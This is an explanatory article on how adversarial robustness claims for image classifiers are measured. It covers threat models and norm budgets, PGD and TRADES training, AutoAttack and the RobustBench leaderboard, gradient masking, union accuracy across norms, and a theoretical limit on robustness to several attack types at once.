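# Whether adversarial robustness gains hold across threat models and independent replications

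## What a robustness claim says and three ways to check it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, slightly, to make a machine learning model get it wrong. Most research on adversarial examples studies image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. A classifier can be nearly perfect on ordinary pictures and still get nearly all altered ones wrong, even when a person can easily recognize them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits that classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. A one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

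Adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs altered to fool it, is the defense that has held up best. Papers that introduce a new version typically report a gain of one or several percentage points in the share of test images the model still classifies correctly under attack. That figure applies to one kind of alteration, depends on how hard the authors tried to break their own model, and often rests on very few training runs. Some papers also credit adversarial training with better calibration (a closer match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right), and those claims have the same limits.

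### What the attacker may change

The standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers. In the most common version of the test, the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8. Papers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and write the limit as 8/255, about 3% of the range. To most people, the altered photograph looks the same or slightly grainy.

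A rule of this sort is part of a *threat model*: the statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. The limit on size is the *perturbation budget*, written ε (epsilon). It means something only together with a norm, which is a way of boiling 3,072 separate changes down to one size. Three norms are in common use:

- The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest single change. The 8/255 rule is an L∞ budget.
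- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, in other words ordinary straight-line distance.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

On CIFAR-10 the usual L2 budget is 0.5, and several papers use an L1 budget of 12. With that L1 budget, an attacker can take twelve of the 3,072 values from zero to full brightness. If spread evenly, the same budget moves each value by about one level out of 255, while the L2 budget moves each by a little over two. An attacker who uses the full L∞ budget, 8 levels everywhere, makes a change with an L2 size of about 1.7 and an L1 size of about 96, far above the other two budgets. Each budget permits some changes that the others rule out, so robustness under one does not guarantee robustness under another.

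The budgets are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, takes its budgets from earlier literature, which set them small enough that the true label should stay the same. Too large a budget makes the test meaningless, because an attacker who can shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues point out. Croce and colleagues regard resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

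A model's measured robustness depends as much on the attacker's knowledge as on the budget. A *white-box* attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the error. A *black-box* attacker sees only the model's outputs, or has to prepare the attack on another network and hope that it carries over. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 model both ways at the same budget. The model correctly classified 45.8% of the test images under white-box attack, 64.2% when the attack was prepared on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it was prepared on a copy with ordinary training. With no attack, the model scored 87.3%.

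### How adversarial training works

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, and most later work has kept the form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and δ the attacker's change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the training, which looks for weights that keep the average loss low even under such changes.

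Exact solutions of the inner problem are out of reach for large networks, so researchers approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). (The name is unfortunate, since the attack climbs the loss.) For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels and seven steps of size 2. The procedure for one image runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget. A pixel value of 120 might start at 125.
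2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For every value, this gives the direction that would raise the model's error.
3. Move every value by 2 in that direction. Only the sign of the gradient counts, not its size. If the error rises with brightness, 125 becomes 127.
4. Pull back any value that has left the permitted range. A second upward step would take 127 to 129, so the attack sets it to 128. This is the "projection".
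5. Repeat from step 2 until all seven steps are done, and keep the final image.

The training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, using their original labels. The process repeats with the next batch, this time attacking the updated model. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training, according to Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*.

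The steps differ for other norms. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) define each step as the one, of a fixed size in the chosen norm, that raises the loss fastest. In L∞, this step moves every value by the same amount. In L2, it follows the gradient. In L1, it changes only one value, which is so slow that in practice attackers change several at once.

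The support for this scheme is mainly empirical. The loss on altered images fell steadily during training, and the resulting CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 45.8% of test images under a 20-step attack. Its *clean accuracy*, the share of unaltered test images it classified correctly, was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. There is also a mathematical reason to expect the scheme to work. Under Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid direction for the whole min-max problem. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because these networks are not smooth functions and PGD finds only an approximate worst case.

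Zhang and colleagues tried to make that price adjustable. They split the errors of a model under attack into two parts, the images it gets wrong anyway and the images it gets right but which lie within the budget of a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\;+\;\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

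The function f gives the model's probabilities for the classes, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises any change in these probabilities when the attacker alters the image, whatever the label. The weight β (1/λ in the original notation) sets the balance between the two terms. On a small CIFAR-10 network, increasing β from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. Two TRADES models can therefore differ by 24 points in accuracy under attack because of β alone.

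### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model gets right under *every* change within the budget. Computing it exactly is generally intractable. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the survivors. An attack that succeeds proves that the model fails on that image, but an attack that fails proves very little, since a better one may exist. Measured robust accuracy can thus be too high but not too low. (A certificate, a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction, gives a bound from the other side, often a loose one.)

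A weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks on one TRADES model, all with an L∞ budget of 0.031. The model correctly classified 81.6% of the images under L-BFGS, an early attack, but only 61.4% under DeepFool, 56.6% under PGD with 20 steps, and 56.4% under PGD with 1,000 steps. Reporting only the L-BFGS result would have overstated the model's robustness by at least 25 percentage points.

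The plateau in the last two figures is good evidence that the attack has reached its limit only if the model's gradients are reliable. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD comes close to that limit. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better, although isolated worse points might exist. But some models show gradient masking, in which the gradients mislead the attacker even though successful altered inputs exist. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model against L1 PGD, and it held up reasonably well against that attack. When they added L1 attacks that use no gradients, the model's accuracy under the combined attacks was 7.9%.

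A gain is the difference between two scores that are each an upper bound, so the gain itself is not a bound. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty on correlated weights to adversarial training, provides an example. On a small CIFAR-10 network, standard adversarial training scored 52.8% under 20-step PGD and 47.1% under AutoAttack, a stronger fixed set of four attacks. With a light penalty, the new method gained 2.3 points under PGD but only 1.2 under AutoAttack. With a penalty three times as heavy, it gained 1.5 points under PGD but lost 0.6 under AutoAttack, so the sign of the change depended on the attack even though the two models and the budget were the same.

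One partial fix is to run several attacks and count an image as robust only if it withstands them all. Croce and Hein (2020), who introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, observe that two attacks can produce similar scores but succeed on different images. Combining their results image by image then gives a lower and more accurate estimate of robustness than either attack alone.

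### Union accuracy

The same image-by-image count works across threat models. *Union accuracy* is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every one of several threat models. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the term this way for L1, L2 and L∞ together. It is called "union" because the attacker may use any change that at least one of the threat models permits. The following example uses ten test images, with a tick for each one that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

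| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 6 |
| L2 attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 7 |
| L1 attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | 6 |
| All three | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | – | 4 |

The average of the three scores is 63%, and the lowest is 60%. The union accuracy is 40%, because an attacker with a free choice will use L1 on image 5, L∞ on image 7, and so on. The three scores aren't enough to calculate the union accuracy. With six, seven and six survivors, it can be anything from 0 to 60%, depending on how much the failures overlap, so authors have to count the images that survive all three attacks.

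The gap between union accuracy and the lowest single-attack score varies. Maini and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit model against whichever of the three attacks was worst for each image. It scored 51.0% under L∞, 61.9% under L2 and 52.6% under L1, but its union accuracy was 42.1%, nearly nine points below its lowest score. Their best CIFAR-10 model scored 48.0%, 64.3% and 53.0%, with a union accuracy of 47.0%, one point below its lowest score. The *S2O* results show almost no gap. When one threat model is clearly the hardest, images classified correctly under it tend to be classified correctly under the others too, so the lowest score closely approximates union accuracy.

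Depending on the budgets, a union of threat models can also include one that adds nothing. *S2O* reports one set of results for a union of three threat models, including an L∞ budget of 2/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 size of about 0.43, so the L2 budget already allows everything the L∞ budget does, and the union effectively contains only two threat models.

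Another check is whether a column marked "Union" reports a true union. In *Generalist++* (2025), it reports the plain average of the L∞ and L2 scores. Standard adversarial training scores 44.37% under L∞ and 56.99% under L2, giving a "Union" of 50.68%, though true union accuracy could not exceed the lower score, 44.37%. Using the true union could change the ranking. The paper's own two-norm method has the highest average, 55.67%, ahead of a rival labelled RMC with 51.95%. But the lower of its two scores is 46.24% and RMC's is 48.32%, so RMC has the higher upper limit on true union accuracy. The averages are not enough to tell which model would rank first.

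### Three things "holds" can mean

Suppose a paper reports 55% robust accuracy, two points above the previous best. Someone who wants to know whether the result holds could run at least three different experiments, which have different consequences for the claim.

*Re-attack* tests the released model under the same threat model with a different attack, preferably run by outsiders. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so a new attack can only lower the best available estimate or leave it unchanged. If the estimate falls, the original number was too high. Mądry and colleagues invited this kind of test by publishing their models as a challenge, and their CIFAR-10 result has held up well. They reported 45.8%, and *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the model's RobustBench leaderboard figure as 44%.

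Other results are more fragile, and a standard attack may not reveal this. Zhang and Wang's model contains several specialised sub-networks and a router that picks among them for each image. When they relaxed their rule on which sub-networks to admit, L∞ accuracy under AutoAttack on a 100-class set of photographs rose from 42.0% to 47.5%. They then wrote an L∞ attack that steers the router towards the sub-network specialised for L1. Under that attack, relaxing the rule lowered accuracy from 38.2% to 15.7%. Anyone relying on AutoAttack alone would have picked the less robust version, but Zhang and Wang kept the strict rule.

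*Retraining* uses the same recipe and threat model to produce a new model, either with another random seed or by another group. The new score can be higher or lower than the original. A lower score does not make the first measurement wrong, but it suggests that the gain came from one set of weights or some undocumented detail, not from the method as described. Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt a recipe from its paper and released code and got 59.92%, compared with the 63.58% originally reported. They could not reproduce the result exactly, though they allow that it may be possible. The spread that Zhang and colleagues report beside their TRADES scores is about a third of a point in most settings. They used a smaller network and a weaker attack, so the comparison is rough, but the 3.7-point shortfall looks larger than a change of seed would explain.

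Testing the same model under a *new threat model* keeps the weights but changes what the attacker may do. A poor result shows how far the protection extends, but it doesn't refute the original paper if that paper stated its threat model. For example, Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model against L∞ attacks only, with a budget of 0.03. It scored 50.7% under L∞ and 57.3% under L2, but only 16.0% under L1, and its union accuracy was 15.6%.

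People often combine these experiments, which makes it hard to tell what went wrong. Mądry and colleagues reported that their digit model, trained against L∞ attacks, also had "quite good accuracy" against L2 changes as large as 4.5. Three years later, Maini and colleagues trained the same architecture against the same L∞ budget and tested it with an L2 budget of only 2.0. It classified 13.6% of the images correctly under attack. Both the training run and the attacks had changed. The earlier test used PGD, while the later one used a broad set of attacks, including some that don't use gradients. The attacks are the more likely cause of the lower accuracy, because Maini and colleagues note that L∞-trained digit models tend to be weak against gradient-free attacks in other norms. Settling this would require running the newer attacks on the 2017 weights.

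## Standard attack suites and public leaderboards

Until 2020, most groups tested new defenses with attacks they had chosen and tuned themselves, usually some version of PGD. A high score could come from a robust model or a badly tuned attack, and readers could not easily tell which. AutoAttack removes that choice by running the same four attacks, with the same settings, on every model, and it has become the standard test for image classifiers. Croce and Hein, who introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, recommend it as a minimum test for any new defense, not as the strongest possible attack.

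### How AutoAttack works

The design responds to two weaknesses of PGD. PGD uses a fixed step size, which heavily affects the result. It also usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. When the model is almost certain of that class, the gradient of this loss can be so small that it rounds to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. This certainty may have nothing to do with robustness. Multiplying all of a model's logits (its raw class scores, before conversion to probabilities) by 1,000 changes none of its predictions but can reduce its gradients to zero.

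Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. An attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective, and the full suite lowered the model's accuracy to 40.2%.

The four attacks are:

1. Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps twice the size of the budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and goes back to the best point so far. It takes 100 steps in all.
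2. APGD on a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), with one run aimed at each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, which searches for the smallest change that pushes the image into a chosen wrong class, again for nine classes. It succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and may query the model 5,000 times.

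In its basic form, the DLR loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - c}{a_1 - a_3}$$

where c is the logit of the correct class, r is the highest logit among the other classes, and a₁ and a₃ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. The numerator is negative as long as the correct class leads its closest rival. If the top three logits are 9, 6 and 3 and the model is right, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. With every logit multiplied by 1,000 it is still −0.5, so inflated scores no longer hide the gradients. The loss turns positive once another class overtakes the correct one. AutoAttack uses a variant that puts the target class in place of the closest rival and adjusts the denominator slightly.

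The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and only images that survive all four count as robust. The table below gives the accuracy (in %) of four CIFAR-10 models under each attack and under the whole suite, along with the accuracy reported in the original paper.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Original paper |
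|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD model of Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Neural level sets | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the PGD model, the results of the three gradient-based attacks differ by at most half a point. On each of the others, at least one attack fails badly, though which one varies. FAB broke no images on the k-winners-take-all model, a network that passes on only its strongest signals, while Square Attack did better there than any gradient-based attack. The DLR attack was the most dependable across all the deterministic models Croce and Hein tested. It never left accuracy more than 12 points above the level reached by the best single attack, compared with up to 59 points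 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD on cross-entropy.

The AutoAttack re-evaluation covered 49 deterministic models and six with a random component, from 35 papers. AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of 48 of the 49 deterministic models, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. For the one exception, the original evaluation had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of that result with far less computation. The six random models all scored lower too. Three of them were tested at two perturbation budgets, and the drop exceeded 10 points in seven of the nine tests. Some of the largest drops reversed the field's apparent progress. For example, adversarial interpolation training had a published score of 68.7%, far above that of the PGD model, but scored 36.45% under AutoAttack, well below the PGD model.

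The models were not a random sample, because some authors did not reply to requests and others could supply neither a model nor code. These counts therefore cannot be used to estimate the error rate of the whole literature, but they show that inflated scores were common in papers at leading conferences. For straightforward versions of adversarial training, the correction was typically two to five points, about as large as the gains that many papers report.

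### What RobustBench admits

Croce and colleagues built the public leaderboard RobustBench around AutoAttack. The maintainers run the attacks themselves rather than rely on the authors' numbers. A new entry needs a public paper and the model's weights, which the authors may share privately. The maintainers can temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it later.

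They exclude three kinds of model because AutoAttack can't test them reliably:

- Models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for instance because they round the pixel values first. Attacks that use gradients get no direction from them.
- Models with a random component. The same image can get different answers on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes, and the noise makes gradients less useful.
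- Models that solve an optimisation problem for every prediction. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Defenses of these kinds often block standard attacks without making the model much more robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has a drawback, since randomness can also bring real robustness and some certificates depend on it. They chose reliable numbers over accepting every defense, and they plan to relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

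AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness even when the model meets the rules. Gradient-based attacks have more information than Square Attack, so they should normally do better. If Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other attacks, the software warns that the result may be unreliable. The k-winners-take-all model prompted this warning. When the maintainers restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, the model's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

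The leaderboard therefore has two columns for robust accuracy. "AutoAttack" gives the accuracy under the standard suite. "Best known" gives the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained within the same budget, including with adaptive attacks, which are designed for one specific defense. The leaderboard ranks entries by the "best known" column.

### The CIFAR-10 table in 2026

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for the L∞ budget of 8/255, in a copy dated 2 April 2026, lists 98 defended models and one ordinary model, which has 0% robust accuracy. The PGD model, listed under its 2018 conference publication, scores 44.04%, and the leader, published in 2024, scores 73.71%. Most of the rise came by October 2020, when the best score reached 65.87%, up from 59.53% in 2019. It has risen 7.8 points since then. Nineteen models published after the PGD model rank below it, although a few aimed at faster training,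 smaller networks or provable robustness instead of the highest score.

The table seems not to have changed since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) also counted 98 defended models for this budget and noted that the newest model anywhere on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Papers from 2025 and 2026 are therefore largely missing, and 73.71% is the best score on the leaderboard but not necessarily the best anyone has achieved.

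### Gains that disappear between the columns

A few entries show a gain in one column but not in another. Each modifies a model that is also on the leaderboard, so the two are easy to compare. The figures are robust accuracies in %.

| Entry | Original model, best known | Modified model, AutoAttack | Modified model, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 leader, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
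| MeanSparse on the 2023 leader, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

MeanSparse is an operation that developers add to a network after adversarial training. It replaces internal features that are close to their average value with that average, so small variations have no effect, which is supposed to give attackers less to exploit. But this also makes the function flat in that range, so the gradient there is zero and standard attacks lose some of the information they rely on. The lower scores come from APGD combined with *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA), which uses the real model for predictions but replaces the flat operation with a smooth substitute when computing gradients.

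Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to add 1.6 points to the 2024 leader. With the better gradients, the modified model scores 0.6 points lower than the original. The same reversal happened with the 2023 leader and with the best model in RobustBench's table for CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. These results remove the evidence that MeanSparse helps, but they do not prove that it does harm, because all the scores are upper bounds.

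Stable Neural ODE adds a block whose output is the solution of a differential equation. In the leaderboard entry, adding this block to a 2021 model raised its AutoAttack score by 4.7 points. A simple attack undid the gain. Altered images prepared with APGD on the 2021 model, used together with AutoAttack, lowered the modified model's accuracy to 64.20%, 2.4 points below the model without the block. Images made for another network worked where direct attacks had failed, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

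RobustBench's warning flag appears on only some of these cases. It marks Stable Neural ODE and k-winners-take-all but neither MeanSparse entry on CIFAR-10. The flag depends on Square Attack beating the gradient-based attacks, and a defense can weaken gradients without making those attacks weaker than Square Attack.

Only four of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries differ by more than one point between the two columns, but the other 94 have not necessarily passed a harder test. For 82 entries the two numbers are identical, in most cases because nobody has contributed a lower result. The table does not show whether a strong attacker tried and failed to lower the score or never tried. The remaining 12 have a slightly lower "best known" score from their own authors' evaluation.

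### Why the leader stops at 74%

The current leader came out of a study of how robustness grows with scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, which they made with image generators of varying quality. They then fitted curves of the form

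$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where L is the loss, which mixes errors on clean and altered images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but E remains however large both become. In their version, B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are.

The curves indicated that earlier record holders had used networks too large for the amount of data. In a test that supported this, a network less than a third the size of 2023's 70.69% model reached 71.59% after training on more images with about the same compute. A larger run, with 500 million training samples, set the record of 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

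The same curves predict that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching human accuracy, which the study also puts at about 90%, would take some 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use. These estimates extrapolate over many orders of magnitude from experiments with one family of networks and one training method. They give reason to doubt that scaling up this approach will be enough, but they provide little evidence about other methods.

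To find out what a perfect score would mean, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 altered test images that the leading network got wrong under AutoAttack. The people got about 64% right on average. If the people and GPT-4 also recognized all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full altered test set would be 90.46% for the people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

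Many of the network's mistakes seem to come from flaws in the altered images. The study counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four judges named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, some with no clearly visible object. In 39% of the invalid images, most judges made the same mistake as the network because the attack had produced something that looked like another class, as with an altered horse that no longer looked like a horse to them.

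This undermines the benchmark's assumption that a change of 8/255 leaves the true label intact. The assumption fails for about 7% of the test set when the attack targets the current top-ranked network, and that network is marked wrong whenever it doesn't give such an image its original label. Without these invalid images, the network would score 79.49%, and the estimated human score would be 96.46%.

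The human figures are rough because they come from only three people, all members of the research team, who judged images made to fool a network rather than humans. The attack also creates new images for each model, so a different model would have a different set of invalid ones. The match between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling is striking, but both numbers are too uncertain for it to prove much. The existence of invalid images is more certain, since anyone can look at them.

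### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy but seldom compare it with what ordinary training achieves. Bunzel made that comparison for 186 models on RobustBench. The 98 CIFAR-10 models for the L∞ budget average 87.5% clean accuracy, 12.0 points below the best ordinary classifier at 99.5%.

Much of that gap arises because the best ordinary classifiers use different and often stronger networks. Adversarially trained models score an average of 7.6 points lower than ordinary models with the same or a similar network. More than half of these pairings use a similar network because nobody has published an ordinary score for the exact one, but the exact pairings give almost the same average loss, 7.9 points. The average loss varies widely by task: 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against L2 changes of 0.5, 8.5 points on ImageNet (a large collection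 of photographs in 1,000 classes), and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, or 14.0 if only exact pairings count.

The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models are on average only 5.9 points behind the best ordinary classifier in clean accuracy, about half the gap for the whole group. So the leaderboard does not show a simple trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The trade-off exists for a given network and dataset, as the TRADES experiments with different values of β showed, but larger networks and more data can raise both scores.

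Bunzel took robust accuracy from the AutoAttack column, so the study names a MeanSparse model as the most robust in every category, including CIFAR-10, where it quotes 75.28%. MeanSparse changes clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than a tenth of a point. But the example shows how later work can repeat a robust accuracy score that a better attack has already lowered.

### Scores at a single budget

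A leaderboard entry gives robust accuracy at one budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured it across all budgets using *minimum-norm attacks*, which search for the smallest change to each image that makes the model misclassify it. If the smallest change found for an image is 6/255, the image counts as robust at a budget of 5/255 but not at 8/255, so a single run gives an accuracy for every budget.

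No single attack of this kind was best on every image, so they combined several and kept the smallest successful change for each image. They divided computation among the attacks greedily, at each stage giving more to whichever attack improved the result most per unit of computation. They built the combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model.

At the standard budgets, the largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test models under L2, lowering measured accuracy by 1.5 points more on average, and on ten of the 13 under L1, with an average improvement of 0.6 points. Under L∞, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five, and AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points, or two images in 1,000. A broader set of standard attacks would therefore change the L∞ table little. It also would not have exposed MeanSparse or Stable Neural ODE, because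 all the attacks in the pool rely on the model's own gradients. Scionis and colleagues warn that their method does not faithfully evaluate defenses that obscure those gradients.

Rankings were less stable than scores. As the L2 budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. All ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under L∞. One ImageNet model led another by 53.9% to 45.2% at the standard budget of 4/255 but fell behind at larger budgets. They were the only L∞ pair to change places above the standard budget, which suggests that most of the movement under that norm happens at smaller budgets. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by the area under the whole curve. This avoids relying on one budget, but it includes budgets that may not matter to a particular user, and the score depends on which other models are in the comparison.

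### What a place on the leaderboard means

Every model on a RobustBench table is tested on the same images with the same perturbation budget and attacks, so the scores are more comparable than numbers from separate papers. If two models have reliable gradients, a difference of several points is good evidence that the higher-scoring one is more robust under that threat model, but a small difference is weaker evidence. The 2023 leader was ahead of the next model by 0.38 points, or 38 images out of 10,000, far fewer than the 727 altered images that failed the human validity check in the test of the current leader. The ranking can also be quite different under another norm.

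But the scores are for trained models, while a paper's claim is usually about a method. One 2021 method appears three times, each time trained on 100 million synthetic images but using a different network. It scores 58.50% with the smallest network, 63.38% with a medium one and 66.10% with the largest. A rival method could rank above or below it depending on which network its developers had the resources to train. Training data is just as important, and the table's "extra data" column is only a partial guide because it does not count synthetic images. The current leader used 300 million of them but is listed as using no extra data.

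Attributing a gain to a method requires comparing models that share the same network, data and training budget. Leaderboard entries that modify another entry come closest to meeting this requirement, which is why the failures of MeanSparse and Stable Neural ODE are easy to see. Even for these entries, each score comes from one set of weights. The maintainers repeat the attack but not the training, so a high rank is not evidence that another group would reach the same score from the published recipe.

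## What mathematical proofs show about several threat models at once

A leaderboard score measures robustness under one norm, and geometry partly determines what it implies about another. The changed images that a budget permits form a *ball* around the original image. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the ball for an L∞ budget of 8/255, or 0.031, is a cube. Its corners are about 1.74 from the original image in L2 distance, but the largest L2 ball that fits inside the cube has a radius of only 0.031, because a larger L2 budget would let an attacker change a single value by more than the L∞ budget allows.

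Even a perfect guarantee against L∞ changes of up to 8/255 covers, by geometry alone, only a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Conversely, a guarantee for the full L2 budget covers L∞ changes of only up to about 2.3/255.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, give the general condition. For an image with d values and two norms p < q, neither ball contains the other if

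$$\varepsilon_q \;<\; \varepsilon_p \;<\; d^{\,1/p-1/q}\,\varepsilon_q$$

Every pair of the usual CIFAR-10 budgets meets this condition. Attackers also seem to make little use of the overlap between the balls. When Croce and Hein attacked ordinary networks on four datasets, none of the successful L1 changes fell within the L∞ budget, and none of the successful L∞ changes fell within the L1 budget.

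### A task where no model can resist both attacks

Geometry leaves open whether a single model could be robust to both kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for one simple task it could not. Each input in this task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

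The feature x₀ is strong because it usually equals the label. The other d features are weak. Each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted slightly towards the label, by η, so they are useful only in large numbers. With 10,000 weak features and α = 2, η is only 0.02. But the sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

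The attacker has either an L∞ budget of 2η, here 0.04, or an L1 budget of 2. The table gives the accuracy (in %) of two simple classifiers when p₀ is 0.95.

| Classifier uses | No attack | L∞ attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strong feature | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Only the sum of the weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.6 |

An L∞ attacker can barely move the strong feature but can shift each of the 10,000 weak features by 0.04, which changes their sum from about +200 to about −200. An L1 attacker can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can change the weak features' sum by only 2.

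Combining the features more cleverly does not help. When the L∞ attacker reverses the lean of the weak features on inputs labelled +1, the strong feature looks like +1 and the weak ones look like −1. The same pattern appears when the L1 attacker flips the strong feature on inputs labelled −1. These two sets of altered inputs have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels, so whatever fraction of one set a classifier gets right, it gets the same fraction of the other wrong. The same holds with the labels swapped. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add to 100%, and its union accuracy is at most 50%, which a model could match by always answering +1.

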